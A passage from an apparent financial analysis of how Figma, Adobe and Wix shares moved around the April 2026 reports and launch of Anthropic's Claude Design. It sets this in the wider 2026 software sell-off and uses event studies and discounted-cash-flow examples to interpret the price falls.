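|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 14 April | The Information's report | $235.66 (−1.9%) | $18.41 (−4.0%) | $63.84 (−3% to −5%) |
| Wed 15 April | Filing date of Krieger's resignation | — | $20.33 (+10.4%) | $70.16 (+9.9%) |
| Thu 16 April | Opus 4.7 released | about $248 | $20.32 (0.0%) | — |
| Fri 17 April | Claude Design launched | about $244.50 (−1.5%) | $18.90 (−7.0%) | $68.24 |
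| Mon 20 April | — | — | $19.00 (+0.5%) | $75.55 (+10.7%) |

Figma lost about $0.7 billion in market value on Friday, compared with $0.4 billion on Tuesday. Adobe lost about $1.5 billion, slightly less than on Tuesday.

Figma's fall on Friday was more unusual than its fall on Tuesday. Friday's fall of 7.0 percent was about 1.5 standard deviations, based on the daily volatility of 4.6 percent from before the April selling. A bell curve would produce a fall at least that large on about one day in fifteen. But the shares had become more volatile by then, and their daily returns from 7 to 16 April had a standard deviation of about 5.8 percent. At that volatility, a fall as large as Friday's would happen on roughly one day in nine, and one as large as Tuesday's on about one day in five. Adobe's fall was ordinary by any measure.

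Figma's fall on Friday was still smaller than the 8.4 percent required for statistical significance in a flat market. It would be significant only if the S&P 500 had risen by at least 0.7 percent that day.

Trading in Figma was also heavier, at 2.2 times its average volume over the previous six sessions, compared with 1.7 times on Tuesday, according to Twelve Data. Volume was the highest of any day between 6 April and 6 May. The heavy trading and the sharp reversal during the day make it likely that the launch caused much of the selling.

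### Why did Figma fall again?

In theory, a share price should move only on news that investors did not expect. If they had been certain on Tuesday of exactly what Anthropic would launch, Friday's launch should not have moved the shares.

Investors were not certain the tool would launch, because a report based on one unnamed person might be wrong, or Anthropic might delay. If Tuesday's and Friday's falls, which total 10.7 percent, were both entirely due to Claude Design, Tuesday's 4.0 percent would mean that investors had put the chance of a launch at a little under 40 percent. That seems low for a specific report that the tool could arrive within days.

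The bigger problem with this calculation is that the shares had recovered Tuesday's loss by Friday. If investors had dismissed the threat in the meantime, it is not surprising that the shares fell when the product turned out to be real.

Some investors may also have expected Opus 4.7 itself to include design tools, because TechCrunch described The Information as reporting that it would. Those who had read only TechCrunch's version might have concluded that the danger had passed when the model came out on Thursday without a design app. There is no way to tell how many did.

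I find the details of the product a better explanation.

On Tuesday, investors did not know the tool's price or how it would fit into a company's work. On Friday they learned that existing subscribers would pay nothing extra, that Claude could learn a company's house style from the company's files, and that users could send a finished design straight to Claude Code. Preparing designs for programmers to build is central to Figma's business but much less important to Adobe's.

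The two companies' falls fit this explanation. Figma's shares fell about twice as far as Adobe's on Tuesday and nearly five times as far on Friday. Adobe's fall was slightly smaller on Friday, when it should have been larger if investors had simply become more nervous about AI and software. But this comparison covers only two days, and Figma's shares often move sharply for no obvious reason.

Profit-taking probably played a part too. At Friday's high, Figma's shares were 17 percent above Tuesday's close. The launch gave anyone who had bought at that close a good reason to sell, even if they thought Claude Design would do Figma little harm.

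Friday's loss lasted longer than Tuesday's, at least at first. On Monday 20 April, Figma regained only 10 cents of the $1.42 it had lost on Friday 17 April. Still, Figma closed that Friday only 1.4 percent below its price before The Information's report, and Adobe closed nearly 2 percent above its own.

### Wix's rise on 20 April

Wix's shares rose 10.7 percent on Monday 20 April, from $68.24 to $75.55, the closing price listed by AlphaQuery. The cause is unclear. A general recovery in design shares probably doesn't explain the rise, because Figma rose only 0.5 percent that day.

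There is little evidence for the obvious explanation, the share buyback. Wix had announced the results more than two weeks before, and Quiver Quantitative's AI-written note crediting the buyback appears to be about the rise on 15 April.

The buyback helps explain why the rise was so large. It had removed nearly 30 percent of Wix's shares, so any change in the value of the business was spread over fewer shares. Monday's rise added about $0.3 billion to Wix's market value. With the old number of shares and the same starting price, that sum would have raised the price by about 7.5 percent instead of 10.7 percent.

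Whatever the cause, Wix shares closed on Monday 18 percent above their close on the day of The Information's report, four trading days earlier. Anthropic launched a tool for making web pages during that period.

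## Why were investors already selling software shares?

Software shares had been falling since September 2025, seven months before The Information's report. From early February 2026, several of the worst days followed announcements by Anthropic, and companies that sold what the new tool could do lost the most. By April, traders had seen this happen in legal databases, financial data, computer security and old banking software, so a report about design software fitted a familiar pattern. Interest rates and high starting prices had also pulled shares down, and Figma had lost more than half of its first-day value before any of these announcements.

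### From Claude Cowork to Claude Mythos

In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent that works through a task in several steps instead of only answering questions. Users give it access to a folder on their computer and ask it to organise the files, draft a report or compile a spreadsheet, according to Law Gazette. The release added to the worries of investors who had been watching software companies for months, The Edge Singapore reported, but software shares fell most sharply a few weeks later.

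On Friday 30 January, Anthropic added 11 plugins to Cowork, each for one kind of office work, such as sales, marketing, finance or legal review. Dubach points out in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that the plugins were open-source files that ran in an early, Mac-only version of Cowork. The legal plugin could review contracts and sort non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic told users on its website to have a licensed attorney review everything the plugin produced.

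The following Tuesday, 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, fell nearly 18 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). RELX, the London company behind the rival database LexisNexis, fell 14 percent, its steepest one-day fall since 1988, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026). The S&P 500 software and services index fell 5 percent after the launch, according to TechFinitive's *Anthropic keeps panicking investors with new features*. Most of the worst-hit companies recovered part of their losses on Wednesday, but ABC News found that all of them were still below where they had started the week.

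Gold and Towfighi of CNN wrote that investors feared companies that use AI to build their own tools might need fewer software subscriptions. Anthropic also worried investors more than an ordinary start-up would, because it supplied AI models to software companies. The Edge Singapore noted that newer legal AI firms such as Legora relied on models from developers like Anthropic, which could now compete with both those firms and the older legal databases. By April, Figma, which also bought AI models from outside developers, was in much the same position.

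Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", and the press began using the name for the whole series of falls.

The most quoted figure for the losses is $285 billion. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) gives it as the market value that technology shares lost within 24 hours. Law Gazette gives it as the loss over five trading days at Thomson Reuters, the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer and related legal technology companies, but those companies weren't big enough to lose that much. Thomson Reuters traded at about $90 that Tuesday (Marchese, *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*), and with roughly 450 million shares the company was worth about $40 billion. The figure must cover a much wider group, such as the software and financial services shares that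 lost $300 billion that week, according to *Anthropic’s Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (Olson, 2026).

The table lists the main sell-offs before 14 April that the press linked to an AI announcement. A dash means the size of the fall is unconfirmed.

| Date of fall | What set it off | Shares hit | Size of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Plugins for Claude Cowork, released 30 January | Thomson Reuters; RELX | nearly 18%; 14% |
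| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6, a new model suited to financial research | FactSet; also S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq | 10% for FactSet |
| 20 and 23 February | Claude Code Security, a tool that finds flaws in software | CrowdStrike, Zscaler and other security companies | 4.65% on 23 February for a fund of such shares |
| 23 February | Anthropic's blog post on modernising COBOL | IBM | 13.2% |
| 18 March | Google's update of its design tool Stitch | Figma | — |
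| 8 to 10 April | Claude Mythos, in restricted release from 7 April | Software generally, including Figma and Wix | 14% over three days for Figma |

Different groups of software shares fell after different Anthropic releases. Opus 4.6 could analyse company data and filings, work that might take a person days, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that shares in companies selling financial data and ratings fell most. Security companies' shares fell when Anthropic previewed its security tool two weeks later, and Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that 23 February was their second consecutive trading day of losses.

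IBM's fall that same Monday was the most extreme, and its shares' worst since 18 October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). It came after Anthropic wrote that Claude Code could automate the exploration and analysis that take up most of the work of modernising a COBOL system. COBOL is an old programming language that many banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM's mainframes. Vlastelica (2026) reported in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* that the shares had by then lost 27 percent in February, potentially their steepest monthly fall since 1968.

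Yet Anthropic launched nothing that day. It already sold Claude Code and had promoted it for this purpose. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of share prices, cites an Anthropic webinar from August 2025 on using Claude Code in financial services, including for modernising old systems. Investors could therefore have sold IBM shares for the same reason six months earlier.

People had also begun using AI agents much more in those six months. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured this on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. Exchanges that ended with the model calling on an outside tool, for example to run code or read a file, accounted for 8.7 percent of all text in August 2025 and 44.8 percent in February 2026. The volume of text in these exchanges grew more than sixteenfold. OpenRouter's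 customers include an unusual number of programmers, so the share was probably lower elsewhere. But the claim that an agent could take over a piece of office work was far easier to believe in February than in August.

Anthropic's announcements did not always bring prices down. On 24 February, the day after IBM's shares fell, Anthropic presented tools for investment banking, wealth management and human resources. Salesforce rose 3.4 percent and the S&P 500's software and services index gained 0.5 percent, according to Fine Day Radio's *AI Company Anthropic Launches Business Tools, Sparks Market Recovery*. Anthropic also announced partnerships with software companies, so investors could read the news as good for those companies as well as for Anthropic.

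### How far the sector had fallen

Even after that day's gain, the software and services index was down 23.5 percent since the start of the year. The S&P 500 was almost unchanged from the end of 2025 and just short of a record high, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*.

Most of the year's losses in software shares had come by early February. Dubach tracks IGV, an exchange-traded fund that holds a broad range of North American software shares. Within a week of the plugins' release, it had fallen to $79.65, 32 percent below its September peak, and the companies' combined market value had dropped by about $2 trillion. Hedge funds that had bet against the sector made $24 billion. IGV fell another 3 percent on 11 February, but two weeks later it was at about the same level, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *SaaSpocalypse… or Just the Next Phase of Software?* (2026). The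 falls in security shares and IBM in late February therefore had little further effect on software shares as a group.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much of the decline came before Claude Cowork. If software shares were 32 percent below their September peak and 23.5 percent below their price at New Year, they must have lost about 11 percent between September and the end of December:

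1 − (0.68 ÷ 0.765) ≈ 0.11

About a third of the fall appears to have happened before Anthropic released Cowork or any of its plugins. This estimate is approximate because the two percentages come from different groups of shares on slightly different dates.

Some companies' shares had been falling for longer. After the plugin sell-off, RELX was worth half as much as a year earlier, and a single 14 percent fall accounts for only a small part of that loss. Adobe and Wix had also lost much of their value over the previous year.

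### Figma's fall from its first-week peak

Figma's shares had fallen further than almost any of these, largely because they had started so high. In the initial public offering, the company and its early investors sold about 37 million shares, only about 7 percent of the company, at $33 each. Demand far exceeded supply. The price closed at $115.50 on the first day of trading, 31 July 2025, and reached $142.92 the next day.

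The table shows how large the fall to the close of $19.17 on 13 April 2026 looks from each starting point.

| Starting point | Price | Change to 13 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price, 1 August 2025 | $142.92 | −87% |
| First day's close, 31 July 2025 | $115.50 | −83% |
| Offer price | $33.00 | −42% |

The 84 percent fall in Figma's shares that Stocktwits listed on 14 April matches a fall from the first day's closing price. Few investors had paid that price, since most of the shares were still held by people who had owned them before the listing. The offer price is a fairer starting point. Measured from there, the shares had fallen 42 percent since July, which is still a heavy loss for a company whose revenue had grown 41 percent in 2025.

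At $115.50 a share and with its February share count, Figma would have been worth about $60 billion, or 57 times its 2025 revenue. By April investors were paying about ten times revenue. A company valued at 57 times revenue has to grow very fast for many years to justify the price, and even a small disappointment can make its shares fall sharply.

In September 2025, Figma published its first quarterly results as a listed company and forecast slower growth. Its shares fell about 20 percent in a day, to about $55, less than half their closing price on the first day of trading. This was four months before Claude Cowork was released. The shares lost another 65 percent by 13 April 2026, and fear of AI probably contributed much more to this later fall than to the first.

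Figma's shares had already fallen after Google updated its design tool, Stitch, on 18 March. This was the closest precedent for 14 April, because Stitch is much nearer to Figma's main business than contract review or COBOL.

In 2022 Adobe agreed to buy Figma for $20 billion, about twice what Figma was worth in April 2026. The companies dropped the deal in December 2023 after European and British regulators objected.

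### Causes other than AI

Some analysts thought AI was being blamed too much for the selling. Joseph Sweeney, an adviser at the consultancy IBRS, argues in *SaaSpocalypse?* (2026) that the larger causes were rising yields on US government bonds, worries about depending on foreign technology, and changes in how software companies charge. He points to a jump in yields in late 2025. When interest rates rise, investors pay less today for distant profits, and technology companies are expected to earn much of their profit far in the future.

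The timing of higher yields fits the autumn fall in software shares better than the February one. Higher yields could well have caused part of the roughly 11 percent that the shares lost before New Year. But they affect every company whose profits are expected far in the future, and they cannot explain why Thomson Reuters fell 18 percent in a day while the wider market hardly moved, or why the worst losses shifted from legal to financial to security companies as Anthropic's announcements changed.

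Private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, had lent heavily to software firms, and Storm (2026), in *Russell’s Teapot*, saw the beginnings of a crisis in private credit. Storm also expected US tariffs and the war in Iran to push up energy costs and interest rates. Trouble in private credit is partly a result of the software sell-off, because lenders worry when their borrowers lose value. It can also make the sell-off worse, since software companies that need to refinance their loans may have to pay more interest or fail to find a lender.

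Vivek Arya of Bank of America thought investors were contradicting themselves. They were selling the big companies that build AI data centres because AI might not earn enough to pay for the data centres, and selling software companies because AI would be good enough to replace their products. Dubach, who reports the argument, concludes that the two fears cannot both be right.

Storm describes growing competition and a developing price war among AI companies. If several developers offer good agents at low prices, customers may cancel software subscriptions while the developers still struggle to pay for their data centres. The savings would go to customers, and shareholders in both software companies and AI developers would lose money.

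### Do AI announcements regularly move software shares?

Listing sell-offs alongside AI products can make the link between them look stronger than it is. Olson reports that Anthropic said it launched more than 30 products and features in January alone, a month with 20 US trading days. A reporter could have found a recent Anthropic launch to blame on almost any day when software shares fell, and reporters rarely write about launches that weren't followed by a fall.

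The February falls are still hard to attribute to chance. Several companies had their largest falls in decades, and the companies affected did the same kind of work as the new tools. The falls on 14 April were ordinary in size, so they are much weaker evidence that investors were reacting to a new tool.

Economists have tried to test the link more carefully with event studies. In the best-known early example, Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to judge which job tasks AI could help with, then added up the results by occupation and by company to measure each company's exposure to AI. Shares in the most exposed companies returned about 5 percent more than shares in the least exposed over the following two weeks, according to the summary in Empirical Economics of AI.

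The first big AI release raised the value of exposed companies, seemingly because investors expected them to save on labour. But the same study found losses in some industries, possibly because AI helped new competitors enter them. A software company can be exposed in both ways. AI lets Adobe's programmers do more for the same pay, but it also makes it easier for others to build a design tool.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers many more events, with share prices up to March 2026. It measures weekly growth in AI use from OpenRouter's records of text processed, money spent and active users. It then estimates how strongly each company's shares moved with that growth over 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market. A company whose shares tended to rise when AI use grew quickly got a high "AI beta".

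Shares of the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas outperformed those of the lowest fifth by 1.7 percent over about a week surrounding 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusting for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent performance, reduced the gap to 0.9 percent, which was only weakly statistically significant. The response to 36 releases by other developers was smaller.

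Major releases therefore shift money between companies in a fairly regular way, but the results don't support the idea that software shares fall whenever a new model comes out. The average AI beta for high-technology companies was close to zero, because some gained from AI's growth and others lost. AppLovin, a software firm that helps app developers advertise, had the highest AI beta in the S&P 500.

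The gap between the two groups also began to open before the release dates. Investors may learn of a model early from leaks and press reports, as they did with Claude Design. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), another study of returns around model releases, measures returns starting 15 days before each release, which would catch much of this early movement.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* studies the events of early 2026 directly, using a much smaller sample of 31 companies. Eight of them, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or modernising old computer systems, and 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that may still use such systems. The paper compares these two groups with the other seven, which are large software and cloud companies such as Adobe, rather than with the whole market.

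Over the three trading days from 23 to 25 February, the eight service companies fell 6.39 percent more than the benchmark predicted, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the count starts on the 24th, the fall is only 0.92 percent, so nearly all of the loss came on Monday 23 February, the day Anthropic published its post about COBOL. IBM's 13.2 percent fall accounts for less than two points of the eight-company average, so the others must have fallen sharply as well.

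The 2.61 percent fall in the banks and insurers over the same three days is harder to explain, because cheaper modernisation should save them money. Investors may have been selling anything connected with old computer systems, or the banks may have fallen for some other reason. The wider market also fell, with the Dow Jones index down more than 820 points on the day, according to Munene (2026), in *IBM Stocks Slide 13% After Anthropic Claims Faster COBOL Modernization*.

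The study describes its results as illustrative. It cannot show how far software shares fell, because its benchmark is made up of software and cloud companies.

The most relevant research is a 2026 working paper by Green, Li and Papanikolaou on the risk that generative AI will displace companies' products. Borri and colleagues, in their paper on the labour market, summarise its finding that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of the Cowork plugins. This evidence comes from a single event, but it concerns what companies sell, whereas the ChatGPT study concerned whom they employ. Adobe, Figma, Wix and GoDaddy deliver almost everything they sell over the internet, so by this measure they were vulnerable more than two months before anyone reported that Anthropic was making a design tool.

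## How can a report of one product lower the value of a whole company?

A share gives its owner part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. Its price therefore depends on the profits investors expect, even decades from now, and news of a rival's product can lower it even if the company loses no sales this year. In a simple model, a 4 percent fall like Figma's on 14 April means that investors have raised their estimate of the chance of a long decline by 12 to 14 percentage points. That figure should not be taken literally, because real prices move for many other reasons. By April, Adobe's and Wix's share prices already reflected expectations of very little growth, so much of the feared harm was in the price before The Information published its report.

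*Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) reports that most software companies whose shares fell in early 2026 were still growing, and that their profits met or beat analysts' forecasts. Investors had become less optimistic about later years. Microsoft's shares also fell nearly 12 percent in January after its results beat expectations. Axios' *The new math defining AI winners and losers* (2026) attributes this to the company's spending on AI, which had jumped by 65 percent and might not pay off.

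### Discounted cash flow

To value a company from such expectations, investors estimate its free cash flow for each future year, which is the money left after it has paid for its running costs and investments. They reduce each year's figure because money that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now, since an investor could hope to turn $100 into $110 elsewhere at similar risk. Investors then add up the reduced figures to get the company's value.

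Nobody can forecast cash flows one by one for ever. The finance professor Damodaran, in *Session 9*, therefore splits the sum into a few years of individual forecasts and a terminal value, which covers everything after them:

value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + TV/(1 + r)ⁿ

TV = CFₙ₊₁ ÷ (r − g)

CF₁ is the first year's cash flow, n is the number of years forecast individually, r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth rate after those years. The second formula follows from the return a buyer needs. Someone who pays TV for the business at the end of year n receives CFₙ₊₁ the next year, and the business also rises in value by g. The cash flow and the rise in value must together give a return of r.

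Growth always slows eventually, and Figma (2025) told its shareholders to expect this. Damodaran caps g at the growth rate of the economy, because a company that grew faster forever would outgrow it. But g can also be negative, which means the company shrinks a little each year until almost nothing is left. Analysts rarely assume this, as Damodaran points out in *Terminal Value*, although 28 percent of American companies had shrinking revenue between 2006 and 2015. Among publishers and newspapers worldwide, the share was 46 percent.

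### A worked example

Suppose a company has free cash flow of 100 this year. Investors expect that cash flow to grow 10 percent a year for ten years and 3 percent a year forever after that, and they discount it at 10 percent. NYU Stern's *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) uses the same discount rate for Anthropic, which it treats as a company of above-average risk.

Growth and discounting cancel out over the first ten years, so each year's cash flow is worth 100 today. Next year's cash flow is 110, worth 110 ÷ 1.10 = 100, and the following year's is 121, worth 121 ÷ 1.21 = 100. The ten years are worth 1,000 in total.

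Now suppose a rival's product will make the company shrink by 3 percent a year after the tenth year instead of growing by 3 percent.

| | Later growth +3% | Later growth −3% |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow in year 10 | 259.4 | 259.4 |
| Cash flow in year 11 | 267.2 | 251.6 |
| Terminal value in year 10 | 267.2 ÷ 0.07 = 3,817 | 251.6 ÷ 0.13 = 1,935 |
| Terminal value today (÷ 1.10¹⁰) | 1,471 | 746 |
| First ten years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
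| **Total value** | **2,471** | **1,746** |

The company loses 29 percent of its value even though every forecast up to 2036 is unchanged. Cash flow after that falls by only 3 percent a year, a rate at which it takes about 23 years to halve.

Next year's cash flow, by contrast, makes up only 4 percent of the value in the good case. Losing all of it would lower that value by about the same percentage as Figma's shares fell on the day of the report.

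Terminal value is 60 percent of the total in this example, and Damodaran notes that 80 percent or more is common. For Figma it was probably even higher. In its *Prepared Remarks* (2026), Figma forecast adjusted operating profit of $100 million to $110 million for 2026 and free cash flow of about the same size. Investors valued the company at about $9.6 billion at Tuesday's close. That was roughly 90 times the forecast cash flow, compared with about 25 times in the example, so almost everything they were paying for lay far in the future.

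The example probably exaggerates the loss in one respect, because it treats growth as free. A company that accepts decline can stop paying for growth. Damodaran values a business that earns $100 million next year and then shrinks by 5 percent a year at $667 million, or at $1,111 million if it also sells the assets it no longer needs. Software companies have few assets to sell, but they can cut research and sales staff. The investment bank Jefferies thinks they could reach operating margins of 70 percent this way, according to GMT8 Press' *Under the impact of AI, is the software industry moving towards "zombification"?*

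### Reading a price fall as a change of belief

Investors don't know which of the two futures they will get, so the price should lie somewhere in between. If p is the probability they give to the decline:

price = (1 − p) × 2,471 + p × 1,746 = 2,471 − 725 × p

If investors initially thought a decline impossible, a 4 percent fall takes 99 off the price, and 99 ÷ 725 ≈ 0.14, so the probability they give to a decline has risen from zero to 14 percent. If they initially gave it a 50 percent chance, the price was 2,109 and a 4 percent fall takes off 84, so the probability has risen by 12 percentage points. A 1.9 percent fall, like Adobe's, implies a rise of about 6 points from either starting point.

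This assumes that only two futures are possible, that investors pay the average of the two, and that nothing else moved the price. The answer also depends on how bad the bad future is and on the discount rate. The table changes one assumption at a time and starts from a probability of zero.

| Assumption | Value lost if the decline comes | Rise in probability for a 4% fall | For a 1.9% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
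| As in the example | 29% | 14 points | 6 points |
| Later growth 0%, not −3% | 19% | 21 points | 10 points |
| Later growth −5% | 34% | 12 points | 6 points |
| No cash flow at all after year 10 | 60% | 7 points | 3 points |
| Cash flow stuck at 100 for ten years, then −3% | 64% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Discount rate 8% | 40% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Discount rate 12% | 22% | 18 points | 9 points |

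The timing of the harm matters most. If AI tools would stop a company's growth now rather than in ten years, the share price falls 4 percent when investors think that outcome just 6 percentage points more likely than before. Tools like Claude Design were improving within months, so the original assumption of ten years of undisturbed growth looks optimistic.

Other changes in investors' assumptions could also produce a 4 percent fall. Investors could still have expected the good future but cut its later growth from 3 percent to 2.5 percent. Raising the discount rate by a quarter of a point, to 10.25 percent, has nearly the same effect. Higher interest rates can raise the discount rate, and so can uncertainty about AI. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, argues that the risks of adopting AI can justify demanding a higher return.

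Figma's rebound on Wednesday is a good reason not to rely on these numbers. If the probability of decline was 50 percent on Monday, in the example it rises to 62 percent on Tuesday and falls to 33 percent on Wednesday, after the shares rose 10.4 percent. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough overnight about Figma's business after 2036 to justify a change of 29 percentage points.

### How a rival's tool would reach the accounts

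A fall in a company's value is justified only if the rival eventually reduces the company's cash flow. It could do so in four main ways, each of which would appear first in a different place.

| Channel | Where it would appear first | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Customers need fewer seats | Revenue | Lower net dollar retention as contracts come up for renewal |
| The company cuts prices or gives bigger discounts | Revenue | Less revenue per seat, with the number of seats steady |
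| AI features cost more to run | Cost of revenue | Lower gross margin |
| The company spends more to keep customers | Marketing and research expenses | Lower operating margin, with gross margin steady |

Investors most often discussed the risk of **fewer seats**. Chessum calls this a central reason for the bets against software shares, because an AI agent can do work that used to require several people's subscriptions. Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* reports that seat growth was already slowing at some software companies as their customers became more efficient. The lost revenue takes time to show because customers on annual contracts usually keep paying until their contracts end.

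**Lower prices** reduce profit slightly more than losing the same revenue through fewer seats, because the company still has to serve every user. In the quarter to February 2026, Adobe had revenue of $6.40 billion, cost of revenue of $664 million and operating income of $2.48 billion, according to Google Finance. A 5 percent price cut would have cost it $320 million, or 13 percent of operating income. Losing 5 percent of its seats would have removed the same revenue but saved at most $33 million in cost of revenue, so operating income would have fallen by nearly 12 percent.

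**AI running costs** can hurt a company even if it loses no customers. Figma's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from about 92 percent early in 2025 to 86 percent in the last quarter. Fortune attributes the drop to the cost of running AI models. The same six-point drop at Adobe would have cost it $384 million in the February quarter, more than the 5 percent price cut. But Adobe's margin had not dropped. Its cost of revenue was 10.4 percent of sales, slightly lower than nine months before.

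**Spending to keep customers** covers advertising, sales staff and the development of competing features. Two months before the first reports of Claude Design, Figma forecast that its adjusted operating margin would fall from 12 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2026 as it invested more in AI. Wix spent about $24 million in the first quarter of 2026 on Super Bowl advertisements for two of its AI products, Base44 and Wix Harmony, according to Barchart's *Wix.com Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

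All four channels eventually affect free cash flow, but that figure is a poor early warning because one-off payments distort it. Figma's free cash flow margin fell from 41 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 13 percent in the fourth. The fourth-quarter margin would have been about 21 percent without a $25 million tax payment connected with an acquisition.

The last two channels are likely to show up first. A company can raise its AI spending within weeks of a rival's launch, while its customers may not decide about their seats for another year.

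### Why a fall can be too large or too small

Traders on 14 April did not know the tool's price or quality. A share price set on so little information is an average of guesses, and it can be far off even if no one made a mistake.

Traders can also sell a whole sector at once when they have no time to work out which companies are at risk. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* found a possible sign of this around 24 February, just after Anthropic's post about COBOL. Trading volume roughly doubled in the service companies that depend on old computer systems, and rose almost as much in the software and cloud companies that the study used for comparison. But volume only measures how much people traded, and investors had separate reasons to worry about some of the comparison companies, such as Adobe.

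Sector-wide selling probably doesn't explain the fall in design companies' shares on 14 April itself. Gulf Times' *Wall Street goes bottom fishing in beaten-down software stocks* (2026) reports that software shares gave up part of their gains that afternoon after The Information's story, so the sector was still up then, while the design companies' shares were falling.

Short sellers can make a fall larger. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. The proportion of North American software companies' market value out on loan, a rough measure of short selling, rose from a little over 0.6 percent in summer 2025 to 1.2 percent on 20 January 2026. By early February many hedge funds held more bets against software shares than on them, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds deepen short positions in software stocks after $24bn windfall* (2026).

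According to Twelve Data, short sellers had sold about 9 percent of Wix's freely traded shares in early April, and about 3 percent of Adobe's. Short sellers eventually have to buy the shares back, and when many do so at once, the price jumps. This may have added to Wix's rise of nearly 10 percent on Wednesday, although the shares they owed amounted to little more than one ordinary day's trading in Wix.

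A fall can also be smaller than the harm it reflects, if investors already expected AI companies to enter the design market.

### How much harm was already in the price?

An analyst can work backwards from a company's market price to find out what investors expect. According to GMT8 Press, Breakingviews, the commentary service of Reuters, did this in February for ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT and staff in large companies. The company was worth $105 billion. Its forecast cash flows up to 2029, discounted at 10 percent, accounted for $27 billion, which left $78 billion for everything after that. This is equivalent to $114 billion in 2030, which implies growth of 0.9 percent a year forever. The same method had given 5.7 percent a year earlier.

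The median for 76 companies was also 0.9 percent. Breakingviews concluded that investors expected most of them to stagnate rather than disappear. Wix was among a few exceptions whose share price already implied much lower cash flow after 2030. These figures depend on analysts' published forecasts, though. If investors expected less cash before 2030 than analysts had forecast, they were less gloomy about the later years than the figures suggest.

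The price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's earnings per share, gives a quicker check. If a company could pay out all its earnings, the terminal value formula would apply from today, and the ratio of price to next year's earnings would equal 1 ÷ (r − g). At a discount rate of 10 percent, a ratio of 10 would then mean that earnings never grow. The ratios below come from Twelve Data.

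| | Adobe, 2 April | Wix, 6 April |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $242.92 | $84.25 |
| Price ÷ past year's earnings | 14.2 | 95.7 |
| Price ÷ forecast earnings | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Implied growth for ever, from forecast earnings | −0.8% a year | +0.6% a year |

Wix's ratio was as high as 95.7 only because its earnings had been tiny, at 88 cents a share. The forecast ratio implies earnings of nearly $8 a share. Profits were not about to grow ninefold, so the forecast almost certainly uses adjusted earnings, which leave out costs such as paying staff in shares. At Tuesday's close of $63.84, the same forecast gives a ratio of about 8.

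Adobe's two ratios differ for the same reason, though by less. Paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, so the right ratio probably lies between the two. Even the higher one implies growth of only 2.7 percent a year forever, which is very little for a company whose revenue had just grown 12 percent in a year.

Twelve Data also puts Adobe's free cash flow at $9.3 billion, so investors were paying less than 11 times that for the company. In the worked example, the company was worth 17.5 times its cash flow even if the decline was certain. Investors in Adobe were therefore already assuming something worse than the example's bad outcome, probably because they expected growth to slow well before ten years had passed. The 1.9 percent fall on 14 April is therefore weak evidence that they thought Anthropic's tool was harmless.

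Adobe's forecast ratio had averaged 30 over the previous ten years. Higher interest rates explain some of the drop, but they affected the whole sector. iTiger's *Software Stocks Are in Bargain Territory* puts the sector's ratio at 22 in March, against a five-year average of 34. Adobe's ratio was less than half the sector's, so investors considered it especially exposed.

Some thought the shares had fallen too far. Analysts had been raising their profit forecasts for software companies while the shares fell. On Monday 13 April the investor Michael Burry made public his holdings in several software companies, including Adobe, whose shares jumped that day. But a low price relative to forecast earnings is a bargain only if the company earns what was forecast. Brad Conger, chief investment officer at Hirtle Callaghan, who normally likes cheap shares, told Gulf Times that software became more uncertain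 the longer his firm studied it.

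## Could Anthropic take these companies' customers?

Anthropic could probably take some of Figma's business, especially from developers, managers and marketers who want a quick prototype or a set of slides. Professional designers will be much harder to win over. Wix is most exposed among new customers deciding how to build a first website, and Adobe is most exposed in its simpler products. GoDaddy is hardly exposed at all. Figma, Adobe and Wix also work with Anthropic. That brings them some users, but it did not stop Anthropic from launching a competitor to Figma.

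### Figma's users who are not designers

Martin Alderson, who blogs about software, made the fullest case against Figma in the week after Claude Design came out. Figma spread through companies by winning over people who were not designers. Alderson argues that this is now a weakness, because an AI agent can do those people's design work. Even a company with excellent designers has pitch decks, reports and minor screens that nobody is excited to design. Claude can make these well enough, although Alderson thinks Claude Design is nowhere near ready to replace Figma's main product.

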